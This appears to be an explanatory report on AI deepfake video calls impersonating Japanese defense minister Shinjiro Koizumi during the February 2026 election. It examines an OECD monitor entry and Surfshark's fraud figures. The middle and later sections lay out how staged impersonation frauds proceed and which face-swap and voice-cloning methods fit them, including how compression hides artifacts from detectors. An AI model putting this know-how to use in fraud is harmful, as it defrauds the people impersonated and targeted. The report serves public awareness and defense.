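# The deepfake calls impersonating Shinjiro Koizumi and Surfshark's warning before Japan's February 2026 election

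## The minister, the election and the two warnings

In late January 2026, during a general election campaign, Japan's defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, warned the public about video calls on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, in which someone used artificial intelligence (AI) to impersonate him. A few days later Surfshark, a company that sells internet security software, warned Japanese voters about deepfakes, which are AI-made fakes of real people, and supported the warning with a figure for money lost to fraud. The two warnings concern different harms, although they came so close together and so close to the vote on 8 February that they look like parts of one story about AI and an election. A fake minister on a video call can cheat the person who answers, while a fake video on social media can mislead thousands of voters without taking their money. Surfshark conflated these harms by citing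 fraud losses in a warning to voters.

### The minister, the app and the company

Koizumi, the son of former prime minister Junichiro Koizumi, belongs to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the period since 1955. As defense minister, he heads the ministry that runs Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces. He regularly appears on camera and deals with foreign governments. On 23 January, he had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he explained Japanese security policy and met the Swiss and Dutch defense ministers, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, January 23, 2026* (2026). He kept his post after the election, and in the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, March 27, 2026* (2026) he expressed regret over a soldier's intrusion into the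 Chinese embassy in Tokyo. An impersonator therefore has plenty of recordings to work from and may be after more than money.

Tencent, a technology company in Shenzhen, China, runs WeChat, an app for messages, voice and video calls, and payments. Most people in Japan use LINE for everyday messages, so a WeChat call from a Japanese minister's office would be odd, at least for someone without ties to China.

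Surfshark mainly sells a VPN (virtual private network), which encrypts a customer's internet traffic and routes it through the company's servers. EU Startups' *European startups get serious about deepfakes* (2025) describes the firm as a Dutch cybersecurity startup. White's *'$3.7B lost to deepfakes'* (2026), which covers a later Surfshark fraud count, appeared under VPN news on the technology site TechRadar. A VPN cannot show whether a caller is genuine. But Surfshark sells online protection, so it benefits when people worry about online crime, and it regularly publishes research that gives them reason to worry.

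Surfshark's *Global map* (2025) counted 38 countries with deepfake incidents during elections since 2021 and put the population affected at 3.8 billion. A total that large can only come from adding up whole national populations, so it doesn't measure how many people saw a fake or believed one. Surfshark's other numbers may still be right, but this is a reason to look at how the company arrives at them.

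### Why Japan voted in February

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called the election at short notice, announcing on 19 January that she would dissolve the House of Representatives, the lower and more powerful chamber of Japan's parliament, on 23 January. The official campaign would start on 27 January, with the vote on 8 February.

She called the election because she lacked a mandate from voters, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae* (2026). She had won the LDP leadership on 4 October 2025 and become prime minister on 21 October, after what she described as a narrow vote in parliament. Her cabinet had not yet faced a general election, and the LDP had no majority in either chamber. Komeito, its coalition partner of 26 years, had left soon after she became leader, and she governed instead with the Japan Innovation Party. Voters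 at the previous lower house election had therefore judged a different coalition under a different leader, and many of her policies had not been in the LDP's program at the time. She wanted voters to approve higher strategic spending by the state, which she called "responsible and proactive public finances", and a stronger defense and intelligence policy, including an early revision of Japan's three main security documents.

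She also staked her job on the LDP and the Japan Innovation Party together winning a majority. People had objected that a winter election would make it very hard to pass the budget before the fiscal year ended on 31 March. Takaichi responded by holding the election quickly, which left sixteen days between dissolution and the vote. That is very little time to find a false video, check it and get a correction to the people who have already watched it.

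The LDP won heavily, in what JCA-NET, a Japanese group that campaigns for communication rights, called a historic landslide. The group was complaining about how social media had shaped the campaign, so it had no motive to flatter the winners. Takaichi was still prime minister in June, when she faced questions in parliament about a disputed recording of an online meeting. According to Jiji Press' *Aide Unable to Confirm Voice in Questioned Audio* (2026), her secretary had told her that the voice in it "sounds similar to mine, but I cannot be certain." If people can be unsure whether a recorded voice is their own, a stranger who receives a call is unlikely to be able to tell by ear whether the voice is real.

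### Fraud and disinformation

A deepfake is video, an image or audio that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Surfshark's *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026) uses much the same definition. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a report from CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil-society groups, applies the word more broadly to any video, audio or image that machine learning has created or altered, whether or not a real person appears in it. This definition still excludes text written by AI.

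The Japanese campaign illustrates the difference. The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*, which draws on reporting by the Japan Times, describes a fake video that placed two party leaders beside a communist-style red logo. It also describes a YouTube channel, with nearly six million views, on which AI-generated grandmothers ranted about politics. The video fits the narrow definition because the party leaders are real people. The grandmothers are invented, so although they may well misinform viewers, no one's face or voice has been stolen, and there is no real person to ask whether the footage is genuine. From here on, "deepfake" has the narrow meaning.

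Voice cloning uses a model fitted to recordings of a person's voice to produce speech in that voice. Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams* (2025) reported a series of attempts to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, with AI. A cloned voice works equally well for theft and propaganda, so knowing that a voice is cloned is not enough to tell what kind of harm to expect.

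Impersonation fraud is posing as a real person or office to obtain money, information or access. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) described a typical pattern in an alert of 19 December 2025, which Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) summarizes. The impersonators pose as a senior official in text messages or AI-generated voice messages, sometimes sent to that official's relatives and acquaintances, and move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. There they may chat about current events, ask about US policy or propose a meeting with someone important. They may also ask for copies of personal documents or a wire transfer, so a request for money is only one possible sign of the fraud.

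Election disinformation is false content spread to influence voters, whether or not anyone loses money by it. The cases Surfshark collected include a call in which a fake President Biden urged Democrats not to vote in a primary election. Whoever made the call was not seeking passwords or bank transfers.

Voters in Japan saw material of this second kind during the campaign. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its 3 February entry, *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election* (2026), records fabricated street interviews supporting a candidate. The interviews spread widely enough on social media that fact-checking organizations issued warnings.

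Morihiro Ogasawara, a professor at Toyo University, surveyed voters online from the night of the election to 10 February. Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026) reports that 921 of the 1,793 people who gave valid answers had seen or heard at least one of five confirmed pieces of false information, and that about 80 percent of the voters who came across such information believed it. False information is a much wider category than deepfakes, so the survey cannot show what AI contributed. It does suggest that warning voters about false content was reasonable, though a total for money stolen by fraudsters is not evidence for that.

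### The warnings in order

Koizumi's warning was the third in a month from a senior figure or office in the Japanese government that someone had impersonated. All dates in the table are in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara warns about a fake investment video that uses his image |
| 19 January | Takaichi announces the election |
| 23 January | Dissolution of the House of Representatives |
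| 27 January | Official start of the campaign; Surfshark publishes its study of deepfake fraud losses |
| 28 January | News of the prime minister's office's warning about fake copies of its website |
| 29 January | The OECD's monitor records Koizumi's warning about WeChat calls |
| Early February | Surfshark's advisory to Japanese voters |
| 8 February | The vote |

Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, is the government's top spokesman. The fake video, posted on YouTube, used footage from one of his press conferences to solicit investments in a project that did not exist. "Any claim guaranteeing a profit is fraudulent from the start," he told reporters, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Spokesman Warns of Fake Video Misusing His Image*. He said no one had reported a financial loss. By then the video was gone and the account behind it was suspended.

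The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Caution on fraudulent websites of the Prime Minister's Office* (2025) warned in December, well before the campaign, about a single fake site that might collect personal information or infect a visitor's computer. By 28 January the office had confirmed several fake sites. Jiji Press' *Japan Prime Minister's Office Warns of Fake Websites* reports that the new sites used video clips of Takaichi, invited visitors to make fraudulent investments and then urged them to enter personal information. An official thought there were probably more that the office had not found.

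Sakai City Consumer Center's *首相官邸や省庁をかたる偽サイトや不審電話に注意* (2026), a leaflet from a city near Osaka, warns of fake sites and suspicious calls in the name of the prime minister's office and ministries. It describes one fake site that offered anyone in Japan the chance to earn up to 6 million yen a month for an outlay of 38,000 yen. It also describes a simpler trick, in which a caller who claimed to work for Japan's financial regulator said that a bank's customer list had leaked, asked to confirm the victim's account number and date of birth, and obtained personal information from them.

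Neither government warning came with a known financial loss. As of 28 January, authorities had not confirmed any financial damage from the fake websites, but they had already heard from people who had entered their personal details. The absence of reported losses is weak evidence that nobody paid, because both statements date from the first days after discovery, and someone who has just invested may take weeks to realize that the scheme was a fraud.

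Jiji Press did not mention AI in its report on the Kihara video or in its report on the websites. Either scheme could have worked with genuine footage and a false caption or new soundtrack. Both cases are plainly impersonation fraud, but the present evidence does not justify counting them as deepfakes.

Koizumi's warning explicitly involved AI. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonation of Japanese Defense Minister Prompts Warning* (2026) describes people who posed as his secretary and then connected their targets to a fake video call with the minister. The monitor's entry is dated 29 January, but Koizumi may have spoken a little earlier. Software wrote the entry's summary, and the entry's classification shows how easily economic harm and election interference can be confused. It lists economic harm, which fits a fraudulent call, but also cites a risk of election interference, apparently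 because the calls came during an election. Timing alone is weak evidence of that risk, since a fraudster may simply find a minister's name more useful when it is often in the news.

Surfshark's *Facebook led in deepfake-related fraud in 2025* (2026), a study of worldwide losses, appeared on the day the campaign officially opened, but its data ended in September 2025, before Takaichi took office. It therefore does not cover the fake Kihara video, the fake websites, the calls in Koizumi's name or anything else that happened in the campaign. Surfshark still cited the study's main finding, a rise in losses from $360 million in 2024 to $1.1 billion in 2025, in its early February advisory to Japanese voters.

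## Establishing what happened in the calls

Unlike Surfshark's figures, Koizumi's warning concerned something that had just happened in Japan, but the details are hard to establish. The sequence of events comes from one entry that software wrote from news coverage for the OECD's incident monitor. A transcript of Koizumi's own words or the original news report would be better evidence.

### One machine-written account

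The OECD entry describes contact from a fake secretary, followed by a WeChat video call with a fake Koizumi whose face and voice were generated by AI. Several people received suspicious calls, and the police became involved.

The entry's summary of the event differs slightly from its explanation of the monitor's label for it. In the summary, the false secretary connects "victims" to deepfake calls. The explanation mentions only that "multiple people have received suspicious calls". Someone who hung up on the secretary would have received a suspicious call without seeing the fake minister, so perhaps only a few people saw him. The word "suspicious" also suggests that at least some recipients noticed something wrong.

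It is also unclear whether the secretary used WeChat from the start or began with an ordinary phone call or a message. This is the detail other people would most need to recognize the next attempt.

Both parts of the entry are labelled "AI generated". The page carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its member countries, so a newspaper that wrote "the OECD found" would overstate the entry's authority. The explanation refers to "the article". If that is literal, the whole account comes from one news report, which software condensed into two sentences.

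### The wrong secretary of state

An error in another entry in the same monitor is a reason for caution. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonates U.S. Secretary of State to Target Officials* covers the impersonation of the US secretary of state that came to light in July 2025, but names him as Antony Blinken, who had left office that January. The impostor posed as Blinken's successor, Marco Rubio, according to Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025), an Associated Press story based partly on a State Department cable. Axios also named Rubio.

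The correct name appeared on the monitor's own page, which links to fifteen Japanese-language articles below the summary. Five have Rubio's name in the headline and none has Blinken's, while most of the rest refer only to the "US secretary of state". The software probably supplied Blinken's name because it had learned it from older text, though this is a guess.

Other details in the entry are correct. It gives the number of officials contacted as at least five, which matches the three foreign ministers, one senator and one governor in the cable. A reader who checked that number might well have trusted the name too.

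The same case appears in the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection of AI-related harms compiled mostly from news reports. Its entry, *インシデント 1141* (Incident 1141), gives Rubio's name correctly and qualifies its main points with "reportedly". The error is easy to find because there are so many accounts of the Rubio case, but there is far less coverage of the Koizumi calls to check against.

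The same mistake is less likely in the Koizumi entry. He had been defense minister only since October 2025, so software that relied on old knowledge would have named one of his predecessors. The false secretary and WeChat are also odd, specific details that probably came from the news report. The description of the scam as "sophisticated" is more doubtful, because language models readily add that sort of word to stories about deepfakes.

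### What is still missing

Nothing about the calls counts as established, if that means that independent sources agree or that someone has published the evidence.

| Question | What the OECD entry gives | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Which app carried the false Koizumi? | WeChat | Reported once |
| How did the calls begin? | With a false secretary | Reported once; channel unknown |
| How many people received calls? | "Multiple people" | Reported once; number unknown |
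| Who were they? | Only the categories "consumers" and "general public" | Unknown |
| What did the callers ask for? | No request mentioned | Unknown |
| Did anyone lose money? | No loss mentioned | Unknown |
| Who made the calls? | No suspect mentioned | Unknown |
| Does a recording exist? | None mentioned | Unknown |
| Did AI produce the face and voice? | Yes, but no test mentioned | Reported once; possibly an inference |
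| What did the police do? | They became involved | Reported once; role unknown |

Police involvement could mean anything from one recipient's phone call to a criminal investigation. The claim about AI is equally vague. An expert may have examined a recording, or someone may have inferred that the man on the screen was a deepfake because the real Koizumi had not called. That inference is weak, because an impostor could also play genuine footage of a minister who is often on camera.

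Police in Osaka had better evidence in a later case, which News On Japan's *AI Deepfakes Behind Fake Police Scams* covered in September 2026. They released part of a real video call in which a fraudster posed as a police officer. Investigators still believed only that the officer on the screen may have been someone else, whose appearance AI had generated or altered. The Koizumi entry's claim that AI generated the video and audio is more confident than that, yet no published footage supports it. AI remains the most natural explanation for a minister appearing live on a call he never made, but nobody has publicly shown that it was used.

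### Whether a suspicious call is a harm

The monitor distinguishes AI incidents, in which harm has occurred, from AI hazards, in which harm could plausibly occur. The Koizumi calls are classified as an incident. According to the OECD entry, the harm "is realized, not just potential", because several people had received calls.

The explanation then lists deception, misinformation and "potential election-related harm". The election-related harm is only potential, and the deception may not have succeeded if the people who answered were suspicious. The entry's classification also includes economic harm, but the entry mentions no loss and no request for money.

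A better argument for the label is that the calls harmed Koizumi. Someone used his face and voice without his permission to approach people in his name, which wronged him as soon as a call connected, whether or not anyone believed it. If the calls happened as described, they justify recording a misuse of his identity and probably an attempted fraud, but not a financial loss or an effect on the election.

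The software applied a stricter standard to an earlier Japanese election. OECD's *AI-Driven Foreign Election Interference Prompts Japanese Government Response* (2025) covers reports that foreign actors used generative AI and bot farms, which are large sets of automated accounts, to manipulate opinion before the upper house vote of July 2025. Japan's digital minister, Taira, acknowledged the threat, but according to the explanation there, the article reported no realized harm and no specific incident. It is odd that a few suspicious calls counted as realized harm when a reported attempt to sway an entire electorate did not, though one can defend the difference because the Koizumi calls were particular acts aimed at particular people.

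Chance also seems to affect the labels. Two articles linked under the Rubio entry have the same Japanese headline. The software assessed them separately and found both times that no direct harm had yet occurred, but it labelled one article a hazard and the other an incident. The label on the Koizumi calls is therefore poor evidence of how much damage they did, and any count of the monitor's incidents will combine failed attempts with completed frauds.

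### Money, information or votes

The callers may have wanted to get money, gather information from people close to a defense minister, or damage a candidate. Money is the best guess, mainly because many other impersonators in Japan were after it at the time. The fake Kihara video and the fake websites of the prime minister's office, both covered by Jiji Press that month, invited people to invest. Kyoto Prefecture warned in a January 2026 leaflet that fraudulent emails in the names of company and local government heads had been increasing nationwide since about December.

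The Kyoto leaflet also shows why a target might not know that a caller wanted money. In its sample email, a supposed company president asks an employee only to set up a LINE group and send back the QR code for joining it. The request for the company's account number and an immediate transfer comes later, inside the group. Someone who stopped replying after the first message could not have told the police about any request for money, and neither could someone who hung up on the false Koizumi after a minute of small talk.

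In a celebrity impersonation scam, the request for money can come from a supposed assistant. Gobo Police Station, in Wakayama Prefecture, described a case in June 2026 in which a man in his forties answered a social media advertisement in a celebrity's name. The supposed celebrity introduced him to an assistant, who ran a study session on investing with AI and told him where to send his money. He made his first payment, of 100,000 yen, on 17 May, more than six weeks after he saw the advertisement. The investment platform showed a profit, so he paid ten more times. He had lost 5 million yen by the time a financial institution alerted the police.

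In the Koizumi calls, the secretary appeared first and the minister second, but the division of labor may have been similar, with the fake minister winning trust and the secretary handling the business. If so, the evidence would be a request from the secretary after the video call, followed by bank transfers. If the scam followed the Wakayama timetable, someone called in late January might not have paid until March. A fake video call can help produce such payments. OECD's *AI-Generated Elon Musk Romance Scam Defrauds Japanese Woman* (2026) describes a 65-year-old woman in Kumamoto who made several transfers to scammers posing as Musk, despite police warnings.

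The choice of recipients would be the best clue that the callers wanted information. In the Rubio case, the impostor contacted foreign ministers and a state governor, who are unlikely targets for an investment scam, so the list suggested an attempt to get secrets even before anyone knew what the impostor had asked. If the Koizumi callers were also after information, they might have called Self-Defense Forces officers, defense contractors or members of his staff, and asked about his schedule or for a password. The OECD entry on the Koizumi calls lists the affected groups as consumers and the general public, whereas the entry on the Rubio case lists government. That difference is weak evidence that the Koizumi callers wanted money, because it comes from the same software.

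Even if the callers contacted only Koizumi's friends, that would not rule out theft as a motive. Impersonators of US officials have also approached the officials' acquaintances, and some have asked for wire transfers. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces this activity back to 2023. Investigators would therefore need to know both whom the callers chose and what they asked for.

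The callers' use of WeChat, a Chinese app, to impersonate Japan's defense minister is weaker evidence of espionage than it may seem. It shows only where they could reach their targets, and a thief looking for people with business or family in China would have picked the same app.

Damaging a candidate is the least likely of the three purposes. Koizumi's seat in the lower house was at stake on 8 February, so he was a possible target, but private calls to several people are a very slow way to reach voters. Attacks on Takaichi in the same election were public. OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election* (2026) describes around 400 China-linked accounts that used AI-generated images and coordinated posts against her. To harm Koizumi on that scale, the callers would have had to publish a recording in which the fake Koizumi said something disgraceful, or call journalists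 who might report it. Such a clip circulating before the vote would be strong evidence of a political motive, but the OECD entry mentions none.

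## How a staged video call works and where it can fail

The OECD entry on the Koizumi calls describes only two steps, a fake secretary and then a fake minister. Police in Singapore have published a fuller account of a fraud that used the same two roles. In May 2026 they announced that a man had paid at least S$4.9 million after a Zoom meeting with a fake Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister. They also obtained footage of the meeting, so readers can follow the fraud from the first message to the payment and work out what each step was for.

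### From the first message to the transfer

The fraudsters seemed to choose business professionals who had already dealt with government officials, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). Someone who has sat in meetings with the prime minister's officials may find an invitation to meet him on Zoom flattering and just about believable, whereas most people would dismiss it. Such a person probably also has money to transfer.

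*Impostor Uses AI to Impersonate Rubio and Contact Foreign and US Officials*, an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek, mentions a case in the United States in which someone texted and called elected officials and business executives in the name of Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The impostor had apparently got into the contacts on her personal phone, and everyone listed there had some reason to expect to hear from her.

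A fake Koizumi would also be more believable to people who deal with his ministry, because ministers do hold short video calls. In December 2025, the real Koizumi spoke for about 15 minutes with NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Video Telconference between Defense Minister Koizumi and NATO Secretary General Rutte* (2025). A defense contractor might find a quick video call from the minister unusual but plausible.

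In Singapore, the target first received a WhatsApp message telling him to attend a meeting with the prime minister. The sender used the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the secretary to the cabinet. The target also received an email asking for urgent funding help over the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. The email came with a letter of guarantee that bore the prime minister's signature and promised repayment within 15 business days.

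An aide is a good person to impersonate because few people know how a senior civil servant talks or writes. Ministers also arrange their calls through staff, so the minister's absence at this stage looks normal. This stage uses only text and pictures, so it needs no AI. The weak point was the email address, which ended in proton.me, the domain of a public email service. A suspicious reader could have stopped there.

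The fraudsters then asked the target to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and he did. In these cases they also asked for a copy of the victim's identity card. Signing an agreement makes a stranger's demand for silence feel like a legal duty, so the target avoids colleagues or relatives who might have recognized that the story was false.

Fraudsters posing as police officers in Japan use the same trick. Kawatana Police Station (2025), in Nagasaki Prefecture, described a caller who posed as an Osaka officer, moved the victim to a LINE video call, displayed a "confidentiality agreement" and took 26.9 million yen. Gamagori Police Station (2026), in Aichi Prefecture, described a man in his forties who paid 1 million yen after a fraudster told him to be alone and warned that talking to anyone would breach his duty of confidentiality.

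Moving to a private app isolates the target further, because the conversation leaves the office phone and company email, where a colleague or a filter might catch the fraud. Fraudsters can present the move as a kindness. In a 2026 consumer bulletin, Fukui Prefecture described fake police officers who offered a video call to save the target a trip to the police station. Someone afraid of arrest will probably accept gratefully and not wonder why the police use a messaging app.

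The false prime minister appeared only after this preparation. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a staged briefing about the Strait of Hormuz that appeared to include Singapore's president, a cabinet minister, foreign officials and people from the investment firm BlackRock. The fraudsters presented the target as a private-sector participant. After the officials had spoken, the false Wong acknowledged the target's attendance in his closing remarks.

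This setting made the target part of an audience, and people in an audience do not interrupt a president to verify his identity. Everyone else on the screen also appeared to take the meeting seriously. The acknowledgement made the prime minister seem to be there live, but the fraudsters could prepare it beforehand because they knew who would attend.

In the Singapore case, the written request came before the meeting, and the police do not describe the false Prime Minister Wong asking for a payment. Afterwards, someone posing as a lawyer contacted the target separately and persuaded him to transfer the money. By then the target had watched the false Wong treat the project as real, so the payment must have seemed like a formality.

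He paid in a series of transactions to a corporate bank account. He lost about US$3.8 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *How victim lost US$3.8 million*. On 14 May he sensed something was wrong and contacted the real secretary to the cabinet, who had never invited him to anything. If he had done this a few days earlier, he probably would not have lost the money. Beltran (2026) reported in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* that the account no longer existed by July.

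### Why the aide does most of the talking

A long conversation is risky for someone impersonating a minister. A person who has met Koizumi might mention their last meeting or ask after a mutual friend, and a fake Koizumi who didn't know the answer would seem like an impostor. Someone posing as his secretary would only seem badly briefed, and could also reply by text after looking something up.

Impersonating someone senior and in a hurry helps fraudsters keep the call short. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in Hong Kong's cybercrime bureau, explained this after a similar fraud in 2024, which The Standard covered in *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. He said subordinates generally don't interrupt their superiors, and fraudsters claim to be swamped and leave as soon as they have given their instructions, before the victim gets round to asking for clarification.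 People also expect a busy minister to hang up after two minutes.

Some techniques also work better in short appearances. *AvatarForcing* (2026) compared a new system for generating talking faces with rival systems. In longer videos, the rivals' faces gradually lost their likeness and color, and their lips matched the speech less well. The new system held up better, so this reason for keeping appearances short is already weakening.

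A short look at a deepfake often convinces people. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) found that participants caught 72 percent of deepfake videos and felt as confident judging them as judging genuine ones. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) compared deepfakes with videos of human look-alikes. Viewers spotted the look-alikes about 95 percent of the time but accepted about 32 percent of the deepfakes of familiar people as real.

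Viewers accepted deepfakes of familiar people somewhat more often than deepfakes overall, even though a famous face might seem harder to fake. The clips were silent and many came from an older collection, so the exact rates may not hold for a call today. But the participants were trying to tell real videos from fake ones, while the man in Singapore was supposed to be thinking about the Strait of Hormuz.

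Staged calls tend to be short, but a long call is still poor evidence that the caller is genuine. In May 2024 an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer, who told them to transfer nearly HK$4 million. Police believed the fraudster had altered public videos and played them during the meeting, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator.

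### What the target may be looking at

Faking the picture and faking the voice are separate problems, and a fraudster can use a different method for each. For the person on the call, the main difference between methods is whether the fake minister can react to what they say.

| Technique | Can it answer an unexpected question? | Delay | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed footage | No | None, because it never reacts | Lips that don't fit new speech; reactions at the wrong moment |
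| Lip-synced footage, made in advance | No | None, because it never reacts | Expressions left over from the original; trouble when something covers the mouth |
| Live face replacement | Yes, through the person behind the face | Often under a second; longest for difficult movements | Flicker, visible edges, errors when the head turns far |
| Generated talking face | Yes, if a person or program supplies the speech | About 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, plus the time to form a reply | A head that stays in one place; loss of likeness over time |
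| Cloned speech from text | Yes, once someone or something has written the answer | The time it takes to write | Pauses before replies |
| Live voice conversion | Yes, through the person speaking | Roughly 0.1 to 0.2 seconds | Traces of the speaker's own voice; unnatural sound |

**Replayed footage** can look perfect because it shows the real person, recorded saying something else on another occasion. The Singapore meeting was similar. Police noticed that the speech didn't match the speakers' lips and that it all came through a single account, no matter who was supposed to be talking. They concluded that the fraudsters had laid false speech over pre-recorded video. They also took the distorted backgrounds and partly hidden Zoom logo as signs that someone had manipulated the pictures with AI. The target paid even though an attentive viewer could have seen these faults without any equipment.

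**Lip-synced footage** would have avoided the worst of these problems. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of deepfakes for testing detectors, defines lip-syncing as changing a speaker's mouth movements to fit new speech while leaving their identity unchanged. Expressions can carry over from the original footage, though, so a minister might smile while announcing a crisis, and a hand or microphone in front of the mouth can cause errors. If the fraudster prepares the clip in advance, the fake minister still can't respond to anyone on the call.

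In **live face replacement**, a person sits in front of the camera and software puts the minister's face over theirs while they talk. They can answer questions, but only as well as their knowledge of the minister allows. The security company Trend Micro helped demonstrate this for Japanese television, in a report that News On Japan summarized in September 2026. The audience saw a familiar announcer until the camera view widened to reveal a different man. The false face had followed the movements of his head and mouth, and his blinking.

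*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested how well live deepfakes work when people are asked to make specific movements. Six volunteers did this in 108 live sessions, using their own faces in some and another person's face in others. They took a median of about one second longer to complete a movement with a false face, though the difference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds between volunteers. Part of the delay came from producing the picture and passing it to the call. In ordinary conversation, people could easily blame a lag like this on the internet connection.

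These faces can flicker, show edges around the replaced area, and break down at extreme head angles or when something passes in front of them. But one of the two programs in the test had a setting that keeps a hand visible in front of the false face. With that setting on, covering part of the face revealed the fake less reliably than sitting still. Faults that exposed older fakes may therefore be gone by the time the public hears about them.

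A fraudster doesn't need much material either. In 2025 *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* described a face-replacement program that works from a single photograph. In high definition it was slightly too slow for a live call, taking 11 to 12 minutes to process a 10-minute video. At a lower resolution it was fast enough, and the fake also looked better.

**A generated talking face** needs no one in front of the camera. *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that animates a single portrait from speech and also moves the face while the other person is talking. A separate voice program can listen and compose the replies. If someone interrupts, the face keeps talking for another 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, which is close to what a person does. The system ran fast enough for live video on two of the four consumer graphics cards listed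 in the paper. The head turns and the eyes, brows and mouth move, but the head stays the same size and in the same place as in the portrait, so it never leans towards the camera.

An impostor's ability to chat is therefore no longer evidence that a person is behind the face. When live face replacement was the only method that allowed conversation, each call needed an accomplice who could play a minister. A talking face connected to a voice program can converse without an accomplice, and a fraudster could run several at once. Nobody has reported such a system in any of the frauds described here.

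**Cloned speech from text** is the simpler way to fake the minister's voice. A fraudster types a sentence and the software reads it aloud in that voice. JStories' *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (2026) cites Japan's National Institute of Informatics as saying that a convincing clone needs only a few seconds of audio. The method is ideal for voicemail, where no one expects a reply. In a live conversation, typing causes long pauses unless a language model writes the answers.

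With **live voice conversion**, the fraudster speaks normally instead of typing, and the software changes the sound of the voice while keeping the words. *MeanVC* (2025) reports a total delay of about 0.21 seconds, including 0.16 seconds to collect enough speech to process. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 0.077 seconds. *Zero-VC* (2026) reports that the delay built into its method is below the 0.04 to 0.06 seconds typical of an earlier approach, but this excludes other sources of delay. Few people would notice any of these delays on an internet call.

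Voice quality is the harder part. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents software that can imitate a speaker it has never encountered, including between English and Chinese. The paper still describes it as difficult to get a close likeness, accurate words and a natural sound all at once without adding delay. In some systems, traces of the original speaker's voice come through. Because the words stay the same, the software won't correct a fraudster's poor Japanese.

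A full live impersonation combines a false face with a false voice, and the face usually takes longer to produce. Unless the fraudster delays the sound to match, the lips will trail behind the words.

### How a poor connection helps

Video calls rely on compression because most connections can't carry every frame in full. The app discards fine detail and mostly sends what has changed since the previous frame. When the connection gets worse, it discards more. *RTFVE* (2026), a proposal for repairing faces in video calls, notes that this keeps calls going on weak connections but makes the picture poor.

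The seam around a replaced face, a slight flicker and an odd patch of skin are all fine details, so they are among the first to be lost. The shape of Koizumi's face and his hair remain visible, and people recognize him by these features.

In *SynthForensics* (2026), heavy compression lowered the scores of the best face-based detection software by 25 to 40 points on a standard accuracy measure, because it destroyed the small traces the software depended on. Three other detectors lost between 13 and 22 points in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026). People don't examine pictures as software does, but they can't notice flaws that compression has removed either.

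A fraudster may therefore prefer poor video quality. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) notes that low-resolution recordings are common in deepfake attacks involving politics. A weak connection also gives the caller an excuse for a frozen face, a late reply or a sudden end to the call.

Genuine calls have the same faults. Faces smear, lips fall out of sync with the sound and people freeze with their mouths open. The man in Singapore could have seen the mismatched lips and reasonably blamed Zoom. How the video looks is therefore weak evidence of whether the caller is real or fake. But even a very bad connection doesn't hide the fact that a recording can't answer questions.

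### Which techniques fit the Koizumi calls

The OECD entry mentions AI-generated video and audio. If that is accurate, it rules out genuine footage with its original sound, but little else. The callers could have played a lip-synced clip with a cloned voice, put Koizumi's face over an accomplice's, or animated a portrait.

The false secretary is most consistent with a recorded video. A recording can't greet people, explain a delay or deal with questions, so somebody else has to. Using a recording would also take the least work for callers who wanted to approach several people with the same story.

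A reasonable argument against this is that the entry describes targets being put through to the minister, which sounds like a private call. A minister who ignores a direct question is much more conspicuous there than at a staged conference with half a dozen speakers. But the fraudsters in the 2024 Hong Kong case also used one-to-one video calls, according to The Standard, and live face replacement was already available in January 2026, so both explanations remain possible.

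A few details from the people who took the calls would largely settle whether the false Koizumi was recorded or live. He was probably a recording if they all heard the same words, and he was live if he replied sensibly to something the callers couldn't have foreseen. The entry doesn't include either detail, or how long he stayed on the screen.

### What the successful frauds had in common

The most often cited case took place in Hong Kong in 2024. Someone posing as the Britain-based chief financial officer of Arup, an engineering firm, invited a finance employee in its Hong Kong office to a confidential video meeting. Everyone else in the meeting was fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, to five local accounts.

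RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that the fraudsters had built the false colleagues from genuine past online meetings. Police said the fraudsters had also found video and audio on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024).

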